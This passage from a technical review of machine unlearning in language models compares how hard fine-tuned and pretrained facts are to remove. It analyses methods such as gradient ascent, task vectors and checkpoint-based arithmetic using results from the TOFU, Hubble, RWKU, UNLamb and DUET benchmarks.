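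The assumption also covers every direction in which the weights could move, which is hard to believe of a large network. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, point out that a model with more weights than it needs can change in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions. If a model had two weights, and the held-out score depended only on the first and the target score only on the second, changing the second would remove the target without changing the held-out score. Knowledge in a real model is unlikely to be so neatly separated, but the degree of entanglement has to be measured.

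The bound also covers only models close to $\theta_0$. A reference model trained from scratch without the target documents would lack the target facts and should retain nearly all other knowledge. Its weights are probably far from $\theta_0$, so it doesn't contradict the proposition. A good solution may exist for pretrained facts as well. The practical difference is that, for injected facts, someone has already saved the model from before fine-tuning.

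The second half of the proof needs only a starting model that knows the target and satisfies the assumptions, whether or not the target was learned in pretraining. If the starting model is $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and the held-out score includes the other injected facts, the same bound could apply to injected facts too. The proposition's results differ for the two kinds of knowledge partly because it measures the damage from different starting points. For pretrained facts, it starts from the model about to undergo unlearning, but for injected facts, it starts from the model before fine-tuning, which had no injected facts to lose.

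In TOFU, the model is supposed to retain what it learned about 90 to 99 percent of the invented authors. Restoring the original weights would erase what it learned about all of them. Under the argument for reversal, this erasure does no harm, but by TOFU's standard it is a failure.

Reversing the fine-tuning has no downside when everything it taught has to be removed. This is the case in RESTOR, the benchmark that teaches a model false facts about real people. Its reference model is the model from before fine-tuning, so restoring that model would give a perfect result.

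### Why gradient methods don't retrace the path

Most unlearning methods train the fine-tuned model further instead of restoring saved weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual reasoning behind gradient ascent is that raising the loss on the forget set should approximately "revert" the earlier training on it. But the whole dataset shaped how fine-tuning changed the weights, and gradient ascent uses only the forget set.

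Adding a retain set doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) describe a small classifier trained on 14 points, four of them identical, that has to forget two of those four. Retraining would leave the other two in place. Combining gradient descent on the two to keep with gradient ascent on the two to forget makes their gradients cancel, as if all four had been removed. The retrained classifier gets 11 of the 12 remaining points right, while the combined method favors a solution that gets only 10 right.

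They also prove that in some forms of logistic regression, the combined method moves the weights in the opposite direction from retraining. The resulting model can be further from the retrained model than the original was. This happens when the forget and retain sets are correlated. The fictional authors in TOFU are not duplicates, but the questions and answers about them share a format and style, so some of the same cancellation probably occurs.

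*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found a similar imbalance when it used cosine similarity to compare the changes made by five unlearning methods with those made by retraining. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for changes in opposite directions. SCRUB scored 0.925 on the samples to be forgotten but −0.280 on the samples to be kept. Two other methods also scored below zero on the samples to be kept, where a separate retrained model scored 0.543.

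Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent worked less well immediately after fine-tuning than after later training. If it retraced the path of fine-tuning, it should work best immediately afterwards, with no later training in the way. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: general instructions, TOFU, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, each with the refusals at a different stage, and then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified form of NPO.

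In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. But slower unlearning often went with better retention of other knowledge.

Yu and colleagues also have a theoretical result about order. They consider two linear models trained on the same data in opposite orders, which therefore have slightly different weights. If $D_t$ is the difference between the weights after $t$ steps of gradient ascent, then

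$$D_t = (I + M)^t D_0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ depends on the step size and the forget set. In a direction where $M$ adds 10 percent per step, the difference is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models should end up matching the same reference model, but gradient ascent drives them apart. It has no information about where either model was before it learned the forget set.

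These findings matter for TOFU because researchers usually start unlearning as soon as fine-tuning ends. This evidence suggests that injected facts are harder to remove with gradient methods because they are recent. However, the forget set in this experiment was a habit of refusing, not a set of facts. All four stages were also fine-tuning, so the experiment does not compare fine-tuning with pretraining.

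### Subtracting the fine-tuning update

A more literal form of reversal subtracts the update from the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

$$v = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0.$$

Adding the vector to the original model gives the fine-tuned one. To make a model worse at the task, they subtract a multiple of the vector from the original model:

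$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \alpha v,$$

where they choose $\alpha$ by testing several values. This goes past the original weights and out the other side, so it can weaken abilities that the model already had from pretraining.

They tried it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The largest version's average accuracy across eight image-recognition tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the eight tasks further, to 3.9 percent, but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3 percent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little loss of fluency.

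Both experiments removed much of a pretrained ability with little damage to what the model was meant to retain. This is compatible with Proposition 1, which requires only that the damage be above zero, but it shows that the damage need not be large. However, recognising traffic signs and writing toxic comments are broad skills and habits, and removing a single fact about one person may have different effects.

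Subtraction works less well when the target resembles what the model should keep. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a simple one-layer transformer, subtraction can remove one of two tasks if the tasks are unrelated or conflict with each other. The more closely the tasks agree, the harder removing one becomes.

They show the effect with coloured digits that a model has to classify as odd or even. When the two tasks were unrelated, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.3 percent, about chance, and lowered accuracy on the other task by only 0.6 points. When the tasks relied on the same link between colour and digit, the best choice was to leave out the unwanted task's vector, and accuracy on that task was still 90.5 percent because the model had learned it from the other task. TOFU's forgotten and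 kept authors have different facts but the same kind of questions and answers, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Unlearning with earlier checkpoints

Rezaei and colleagues developed a version of subtraction called model state arithmetic, which uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the target data and fine-tune it on the forget set alone. The resulting change in its weights is the forget vector $v_f$. They then fine-tune the checkpoint on an equally large sample of the retain set to get a retain vector $v_r$, and apply both to the final model:

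$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha v_f + \beta v_r.$$

This keeps whatever else the model has learned since the checkpoint, which restoring the checkpoint would lose. An ordinary task vector for unlearning starts from the final model, which already knows the target. Rezaei and colleagues suspect this makes the vector a noisier estimate of how the target data changed the model.

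They tested the method on the largest TOFU task, which removes 20 of the 200 authors, using the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct answer, the reference model's answer and several wrong ones, then picked the closest. It agreed with a human judge in 96 percent of 200 cases. For questions about forgotten authors, the table shows the percentage where the closest answer was not the correct one and the percentage where it was the reference model's. For questions about other authors, it shows the percentage where the model kept the right information.

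| Model or method | Correct answer forgotten | Closest to reference model | Other authors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| Reference model | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Checkpoint just before TOFU | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82 | 45 | 83 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78 | 31 | 64 |
| Ordinary task vector | 53 | 26 | 82 |
| Gradient difference | 45 | 23 | 83 |
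| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |

The researchers had the checkpoint from just before TOFU fine-tuning, which is exactly the model that Proposition 1 would restore without loss. Using it to remove only 20 of the 200 authors still reduced retention of the others from 94 to 82 percent. The weight change from fine-tuning on all 200 authors together isn't the sum of the changes from fine-tuning on each one separately, so subtracting a vector for 20 of them can't exactly undo their share.

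The method was much better than an ordinary task vector at removing the target facts, and it preserved about as much other knowledge. RMU removed more of the target facts and preserved more other knowledge, but the resulting model often refused to answer, so it seldom behaved like the reference model. A refusal can also reveal that someone asked for the facts to be removed.

Removing more authors also lowered retention further. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, retention was 98 percent before unlearning. With the checkpoint just before TOFU, it was 97 percent after removing two authors, 88 percent after ten and 85 percent after 20.

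Model state arithmetic came much closer to a full reversal on RESTOR, which has no injected facts to preserve. Training on false facts had lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 64.8 to 44.3 percent. The method raised it to 64.0 percent, compared with 48.5 for NPO and 44.5 for an ordinary task vector.

### The equivalent for pretrained facts

To reverse pretraining in the same way, a developer would need a checkpoint from before the model first saw the target. For a famous person, there may be no useful checkpoint, because text about that person probably appears in the training data from the earliest batches onward.

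Rezaei and colleagues tested a small version of this problem by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. When their method used a checkpoint from before all this fine-tuning, the model forgot the correct answer to 76 percent of the questions about the target authors and retained it for 89 percent of the others. With a checkpoint from after the first round of TOFU, the figures were 67 and 71 percent. The checkpoint therefore has to come from before the first exposure, but the OLMo results show that using one from too early also does damage.

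A developer could instead resume pretraining from a clean checkpoint and leave out the target documents. Rewind-to-Delete, a method by Mu and Klabjan, retrains an earlier checkpoint on the retained data and has mathematical guarantees. The compute this requires depends on how much training has to be repeated. OLMo 2 had been trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens when Rezaei and colleagues began fine-tuning it, so resuming from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens would mean repeating about seven-eighths of that training.

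Amnesiac unlearning avoids the retraining by saving the change in the weights at every step that might later need to be undone, along with a record of which examples were in each batch. At two bytes per weight, one saved update for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 100,000 of them would take 1.4 petabytes. The developer would have to save them from the start of training. Each batch of pretraining data also mixes many documents, so subtracting its update to remove one document would remove some of what the model learned from the others, and it would not undo the update's influence on later training.

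## Invented facts placed in the pretraining data

Most direct comparisons of injected and pretrained knowledge, including the one by Chew and colleagues, vary both whether the subject is real and the stage of training at which the model learns about it. Putting facts about invented people into the pretraining data separates the two factors. Comparing these people with TOFU's fictional authors would show the effect of the training stage, since both groups are invented. Comparing them with celebrities would show the effect of the subject being real, since the model learned about both groups in pretraining.

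This design also keeps most of the control that makes TOFU convenient, but it requires a pretraining run. Krishnan and colleagues limited the compute needed by training small GPT-2 models on invented biographies. Wei and colleagues built Hubble, a set of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Matched pairs of models

Hubble has eight main models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. The standard version is ordinary web text, and the perturbed version is the same text in nearly the same order with extra passages inserted. Training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

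The inserted passages include biographies of invented people, all written from one template. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona, and gives her university, date of birth, email address and a 32-character identifier. Wei and colleagues drew nationalities and occupations from YAGO, a database of facts about the real world, then picked names, birthplaces and universities to suit the nationality. They chose the other details at random. A model can therefore partly predict some details, such as a birthplace, but not the identifier.

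Other insertions come from real sources, including 1,000-character passages from old books and the opening sentences of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court cases describe real and mostly obscure people, much like those who Maini and colleagues expect will ask for erasure. Wei and colleagues did not use the court cases in their unlearning test.

They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The smaller datasets had no groups with 4 or 64 copies, and the groups with the most copies generally had fewer texts. Because the assignment is random, the number of copies is unrelated to anything else about the person, whereas famous real people differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how often they appear in the training data. The texts with zero copies show how the model handles similar material it has never seen.

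The researchers inserted each text between two web documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it, so that the model processed it like any other page. They first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions and would have made the copy counts wrong. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller training set and 0.016 percent of the larger one, and did not reduce the models' general ability.

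### Repetition and dilution

Wei and colleagues measured memorisation partly with an attack that uses the model's loss to tell inserted biographies from unseen ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the scores for the perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of each biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
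| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had seen none of these biographies, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same groups.

With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the training set. They compared only two sizes, but if the pattern continued, 256 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 7,680 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. Thirty pages mentioning a private person in that larger dataset would correspond to a single copy in Hubble, and with a single copy the attack barely beat guessing. This conversion is rough because larger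 models memorise text from fewer copies.

### The unlearning test

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the perturbed model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They took the texts with 256 copies, made half of them the forget set, and tried to keep the other half. Both halves have the same format and number of copies, so a method can't succeed by removing everything that looks like a biography. They used a third group of texts, with zero copies, to check whether unlearning also damaged the model's handling of similar material it wasn't trained on.

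They ran the test separately on biographies and passages from little-read books. For the biographies, the model had to use the preceding text to choose the correct detail from a list. For the books, they measured the log-probability of the passage, adjusted for length. The book passages are real text, so only the biographies belong in the table's cell for invented subjects learned in pretraining.

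The researchers tried three methods:

- RMU, which scrambles activations, updated three layers.
- Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text no longer resemble the original ones. It used LoRA.
- SatImp is a form of gradient ascent that weights each token according to how confidently the model predicts it. It updated all the weights.

The aim was to match the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model on everything else. None of the three methods achieved this, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards the standard one on the forget set, but they also damaged its handling of the texts to be kept and of unseen texts. The search tried up to 54 combinations of settings for RMU but only eight for representation rerouting, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all of them failed.

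The main test used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set, which gave the other biographies no direct protection. In Appendix G, Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the texts to be kept as the retain set. Their plots allow only approximate figures:

| Worst result at any setting | WikiText as retain set | Kept texts as retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of kept book passages | −20 | −4 |
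| Log-probability of unseen book passages | −18 | −9 |
| Accuracy on unseen biographies | 10% | 31% |

Accuracy on unseen biographies was about a third before unlearning, because details such as birthplace and university tend to go together. At 10 percent accuracy, the model did no better than guessing. Training on the kept texts prevented the worst damage, but no setting reached the goal. RMU and representation rerouting performed worse overall than with WikiText.

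Ma and colleagues found that several unlearning methods did extra damage to other injected facts. Unlearning did similar damage to Hubble's biographies, which the model had learned in pretraining. This kind of damage therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, and a shared format may be enough to cause it. The two studies used different methods and measures, so they don't show whether fine-tuning makes the damage worse.

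The standard model is an imperfect reference for this test because it was not trained on the biographies to be kept either. Perturbed models assign higher probability to unseen biographies than standard models do, because they have learned the template from other people's biographies. A perfect unlearning method should therefore leave the forgotten biographies slightly more probable than they are under the standard model.

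### Later unlearning work

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on Hubble, TOFU, MUSE and RWKU, which together cover all four combinations of subject and training stage. Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on Hubble. The paper introduces a method, also called SHRED, that needs no retain set. The method ranks the tokens in each forget-set text by the probability the model gives them and, by default, selects the least probable half. In Dora Sloan's biography, it would probably select "Phoenix" but not "was born in". It then trains the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions, but with the target probability of each selected token set to zero.

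The table shows some of the results. Lower is better in every column except the last. The TOFU score is the average probability of the correct answers about forgotten authors, and the Hubble score is the overlap between the model's continuation and the original biography.

| Method | TOFU, forgotten authors | Hubble, forgotten biographies | RWKU, target facts | RWKU, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
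| Gradient ascent | 0.181 | 0.394 | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.988 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.294 | 0.964 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| RMU with a retain term | 0.823 | 0.850 | 35.0 | 46.5 |
| SHRED | 0.055 | 0.113 | 27.7 | 56.5 |

Before unlearning, the Hubble score was 1.000, and the two RWKU scores were 80.1 and 63.5.

TOFU and Hubble both use invented people, so the first two columns seem to isolate the effect of the training stage. Gradient difference removed all of the TOFU facts and almost none of the Hubble facts, and the gap was similar for NPO. There are good reasons to doubt this comparison, even though it looks like strong evidence that pretraining makes facts harder to remove.

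The two scores measure different things. The probability of an answer can fall far while each correct word remains the most likely next word, so the model still recites the answer. After gradient ascent on TOFU, the average probability was only 0.181, but Hu and colleagues print an example in which the model still gave an author's correct date of birth. NPO might therefore have had similar effects on both datasets.

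That can't explain the results for gradient difference. The method left the TOFU model repeating a meaningless string of Cyrillic characters, but it had almost no effect on Hubble, where the MMLU score went from 0.501 to 0.500. On RWKU, whose facts also come from pretraining, it removed most of the target facts and more than half of the model's general ability, so the training stage alone can't explain why it had so little effect on Hubble. The strength of the unlearning probably differed between the tests. The models also differed in size. Hu and colleagues list a 1-billion-parameter model for TOFU, while Hubble's had 8 billion parameters.

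SHRED's own result is more informative. Its Hubble score of 0.113 almost matched the standard model's 0.119, and MMLU rose slightly, from 0.501 to 0.512. A method can therefore stop a model from reciting invented biographies learned in pretraining without reducing its general ability. However, Hu and colleagues measured retention on Hubble only with MMLU and did not report the effect on the other biographies, where the earlier methods failed. SHRED probably did some damage to those biographies, because on TOFU it reduced the average probability of answers about authors the model was meant to remember from 0.99 to 0.74.

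A less formal test comes from *hubble-1b-npo-unlearned*, a model that someone uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face. It applied NPO with LoRA to the smaller perturbed model, using the 268 biographies with at least 64 copies as the forget set and 2,232 others as the retain set. The forget loss fell from 13.86 to about 9.5. NPO's loss always starts at

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2,$$

which is 13.86 when $\beta$ is 0.1. By the NPO formula, a loss of 9.5 means that the log-probability of a typical target had fallen by about 5. Meanwhile, the loss on the biographies to be kept rose from about 1.7 to 3.0, even though they were in the retain set. This was a single run that stopped early, but it points to the same problem with near neighbours.

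The upload also helps show how small Hubble's unlearning test is. Across Hubble's insertions, about twice as many texts have 64 copies as have 256. If that ratio holds for the biographies, about 90 of them have 256 copies, and the forget set contains only about 45 people.

A different approach is to prepare for unlearning during pretraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes a model that stores what it learns from the Harry Potter books in a "sink", a part of the network that developers can switch off. With the sink off, the model matched one retrained without the books in its loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. Knowledge learned in pretraining can be easy to remove if developers plan for it, but this does not help with models they have already trained.

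### When the model sees the facts

Facts injected by fine-tuning are always among the last things a model learns. To see how timing affects memorisation, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the texts during only one half of training for two models and only one quarter for the other four.

When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, the finished model revealed more of them than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread throughout training. Tests on saved checkpoints show that, for texts with 256 copies, memorisation rose while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last one, and then declined. About 75 billion tokens of other text after the first quarter were enough to make the model forget, without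 any unlearning method.

TOFU's facts about invented authors resemble the facts inserted in the last quarter of pretraining, because unlearning usually begins before any other training can weaken the model's memory of them. These results suggest that injected facts should be unusually easy to extract when unlearning begins. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that gradient methods removed refusals more slowly when the model had learned them last.

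But a fact that is easy to extract is not necessarily hard to remove. The decline in the saved checkpoints shows that a model can lose even a text repeated 256 times in its training data once the copies stop appearing. Pretrained facts in an unlearning test have already survived this process, because researchers choose facts the model can still reproduce at the end of training. Injected facts have not been through any later training, so they could be both easier to extract and easier to disrupt. The timing experiment doesn't settle this, because Wei and colleagues did not try to unlearn anything from those six models.

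The timing results may reflect step size as well as recency. The step size in Hubble's training fell from 0.0004 near the start to 0.00004 at the end, so text learned early was followed by larger changes to the weights as well as more training. Fine-tuning has its own step size and often makes many passes through a small dataset, so it isn't simply a continuation of the last quarter of pretraining.

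### Exact copies and the missing comparison

The training data for Hubble's main models contained the same biography up to 256 times, word for word, whereas documents about a real person usually describe them in many different ways. To test whether this difference matters, Wei and colleagues trained two models on paraphrases instead. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each biography as many times as it was due to appear, keeping every detail.

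The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the missing detail with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for the model trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high copy counts. Training on exact copies seems to make recall depend more on the original wording. For example, the model could produce a person's identifier after reading the rest of the biography, but not from the name alone.

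This limits what the unlearning test shows about real facts. A method might disrupt a memorised passage without removing a fact learned from many differently worded documents. Wei and colleagues did not run their unlearning test on the paraphrase models. Even in those models, Dora Sloan also differs from real people because no other documents connect her to a spouse, an employer or a famous event.

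Hubble's most important gap is the lack of models that learned the same biographies by fine-tuning. It shows that unlearning invented facts from pretraining is difficult, but not whether it is more difficult than unlearning the same facts after fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a standard model, which was not trained on the biographies, until it has memorized the inserted texts as strongly as the perturbed model. They could then run the same unlearning methods on both. This would not require another pretraining run, because Wei and colleagues have released the models, data and code.

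## How often a real fact appeared in training

A model is trained on far more text about RWKU's celebrities than about TOFU's invented authors. Frequency could therefore explain part of the gap between celebrities and invented people, regardless of the stage of training or whether the subject exists. Krishnan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in two experiments, one on invented people and one on real facts.

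### Biographies that appeared ten times as often

For the invented people, Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training data contained 10,000 biographies, along with questions and answers for half of the people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. ChatGPT wrote 50 templates for each kind of sentence, enough for $50^6$, or about 15.6 billion, combinations.

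About 1,670 people had ten biographies each, with the same facts in different wording. Another group of the same size had one biography each. The training data included no questions about either group, so the models had to learn to answer questions from examples about other people. By the end of training, they completed biographies with about 99 percent accuracy and correctly answered roughly 80 percent of the questions about both groups.

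The unlearning methods then trained only on questions and answers. When the researchers removed facts about people's employers from the smallest model, its score on the target questions fell well below 20 percent for both groups. But when they gave it the opening of a biography to complete, its score was still about 20 points higher for the frequent group. A test that used only questions would have shown almost no effect of frequency.

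The pattern held at all four sizes with gradient ascent and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with its former self. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, SimNPO's forget loss in these runs was

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right),$$

so, as with NPO, the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Refusal training was the exception, because it left the biographies of both groups almost intact. Larger models also hid more than they forgot. They suppressed answers to the target questions more thoroughly than small models did, yet kept more of the matching biographies.

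This result is the clearest evidence that frequency matters. The people in both groups are invented, the models learned about them in the same training run, and a person with ten biographies has no more facts or relatives than a person with one. So the many facts and people connected to a real celebrity can't explain the result.

However, the facts in the frequent group were also worded in more ways. The completion test used newly drawn templates, which may have favoured people whose facts had appeared in several forms during training. Hubble's models recalled facts better from a name alone when they had been trained on many paraphrases, so variety in wording could account for some of the 20 points. The less frequent facts were also repeated often, because training lasted 100 passes. Even a single biography was seen at least 100 times, compared with about five times for a fact in TOFU.

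### Capitals, book authors and other real facts

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public, so they could count how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They made three sets of questions, on capitals, book authors and a mixture of topics from Wikipedia, and divided each set by how often its facts appeared. The table shows the median counts for the groups they tried to remove.

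| Questions | Less frequent group | More frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The researchers did not teach the model any of these facts beforehand. They tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training on one group at a time, with facts of medium frequency as the retain set. They then tested the model with reworded questions and with a true-or-false prompt. The prompt contained ten worked examples of true and false answers, followed by a target question with its correct answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

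For the same loss of general ability, scores on both tests fell further for the less frequent facts. The model either kept answering questions about the frequent facts or stopped answering them but still scored at least 99 percent on the true-or-false test. For example, a model that no longer names Beijing when asked for China's capital may still recognise it as the right answer.

Comparing the groups at the same loss of general ability largely avoids the problem with GEMMU's shared settings. But the measured loss depends on the test. Scores on ordinary questions fell considerably in some runs, while scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag did not fall. Krishnan and colleagues also report that during their search for good settings, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

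The results for books are weaker than the overall summary suggests. In their plot captions, the researchers claim a frequency effect for capitals and the mixed questions on both tests with all three methods. For books, they claim it only on reworded questions with gradient ascent, only on the true-or-false test with refusal training, and on neither test with SimNPO. The frequency explanation would predict a smaller effect for books, because they had the smallest ratio between the groups.

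Counting exact titles may also have obscured the difference. One of the "infrequent" books is *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, a title that appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times in the training data. Most writers call the play *Othello*, so the fact surely appears far more often than that.

Among the mixed questions, some of the most frequent facts are easy to guess. Three of the top examples are questions about which continent Canada, Mozambique or Libya is in. The infrequent examples include questions about which companies published particular video games. A model that had lost a specific fact about Libya could still output "Africa" based on other facts it retained about the country, and the lost fact would appear to have survived unlearning.

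### Rare and popular facts in UNLamb

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, built a larger test of the same idea. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions about real subjects, ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. They removed the least popular or the most popular 5, 10 or 15 percent of the facts from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also ran the 10 percent task on Gemma 7B.

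The table gives ROUGE scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10 percent task, where each forget set has 1,160 facts. The "other facts" are the 80 percent of the benchmark that is in neither forget set.

| Method | Rare targets | Other facts, after removing rare ones | Popular targets | Other facts, after removing popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
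| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove. Gradient difference and RMU did leave more of the popular facts in place, but gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than the rare ones and also did much more damage elsewhere. After NPO, the score on other facts about the same subjects was 0.952 when the targets were rare and 0.773 when they were popular. Most of this damage did not show up on general tests. Gradient ascent on popular facts cut the score on the rest of the benchmark by more than half but lowered MMLU only from 0.670 to 0.659.

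Every run in the table used the same step size, so the amount of forgetting varied along with the damage. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also ran gradient difference with different weights on the retain term, which gave several combinations of forgetting and retention for each kind of fact.

| Weight on retain term | Rare targets | Other facts | Popular targets | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
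| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.3, the model kept the same share of other facts whether the targets were popular or rare, and it forgot slightly more of the popular targets. Where the two ranges overlap, removing popular facts did not make the model lose more of the other facts. Popular facts were much more sensitive to the weight, though. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 changed the popular targets from mostly forgotten to almost entirely retained, but had little effect on the rare ones. This supports Borisiuk and colleagues' narrower claim that the range of safe settings is smaller for popular facts.

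In Gemma, gradient ascent lowered the score on the rare targets from 0.46 to 0.25 but the score on the popular ones only from 0.91 to 0.85, and it left the other facts unharmed. In Llama, it had removed most of the popular facts but badly damaged other facts. Popularity changed the outcome in opposite directions in the two models, although the researchers take the Gemma results as confirmation of the Llama results.

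### Which of these facts came from pretraining

Before any unlearning, Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned every model on all 11,600 facts so that each would start with the same knowledge. This step changes what the comparison measures. Before fine-tuning, the largest Llama model scored 0.051 on the rarest 15 percent of facts and 0.536 on the most popular 15 percent. Fine-tuning therefore taught it nearly all of the rare facts, but it already knew many of the popular ones.

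The rare targets thus resembled injected knowledge about real subjects, like the news articles in MUSE. The popular targets were largely pretrained knowledge that fine-tuning had reinforced. The differences between the two groups could come from how often the facts appeared in pretraining, the stage at which the model learned them, or both. Borisiuk and colleagues describe the benchmark as testing organically acquired knowledge instead of artifacts of fine-tuning, but few of the rare facts fit that description.

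The results are still useful for the question about injected facts. Every subject in UNLamb is real, yet on Llama, facts taught by fine-tuning and facts known from pretraining responded differently to the same methods. The smaller models add little evidence because they scored only 0.160 and 0.211 on the rare targets even after fine-tuning, which left little knowledge to remove.

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) corrected the problem in a second benchmark, DUET. They kept only the 28,600 questions that the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model could already answer approximately. They measured each fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to its subject and answer. They then tried to remove either 482 rare or 482 popular facts about cities from both the original model and a copy they had fine-tuned on all the DUET facts. The table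 shows accuracy as judged by another language model.

| Model and targets | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rare | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| Original, popular | 0.915 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.773 | 0.507 | 0.572 | 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.862 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.276 |

In the original model, accuracy fell about twice as far on the rare facts as on the popular ones, which agrees with the OLMo experiment. In the fine-tuned copy, accuracy fell more than twice as far on the popular facts as on the rare ones. Removing the popular facts also harmed that copy's other knowledge more. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the retained facts was 0.555 when the targets were popular and 0.842 when they were rare.

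Borisiuk and colleagues found that the original model's ROUGE score on the popular targets rose during unlearning, from 0.766 to about 0.92, while its judged accuracy fell over the same runs. They suggest that the model was relearning the facts. It seems more likely that the model changed the wording of its answers, so that they overlapped more with the expected ones even as more of them became wrong.

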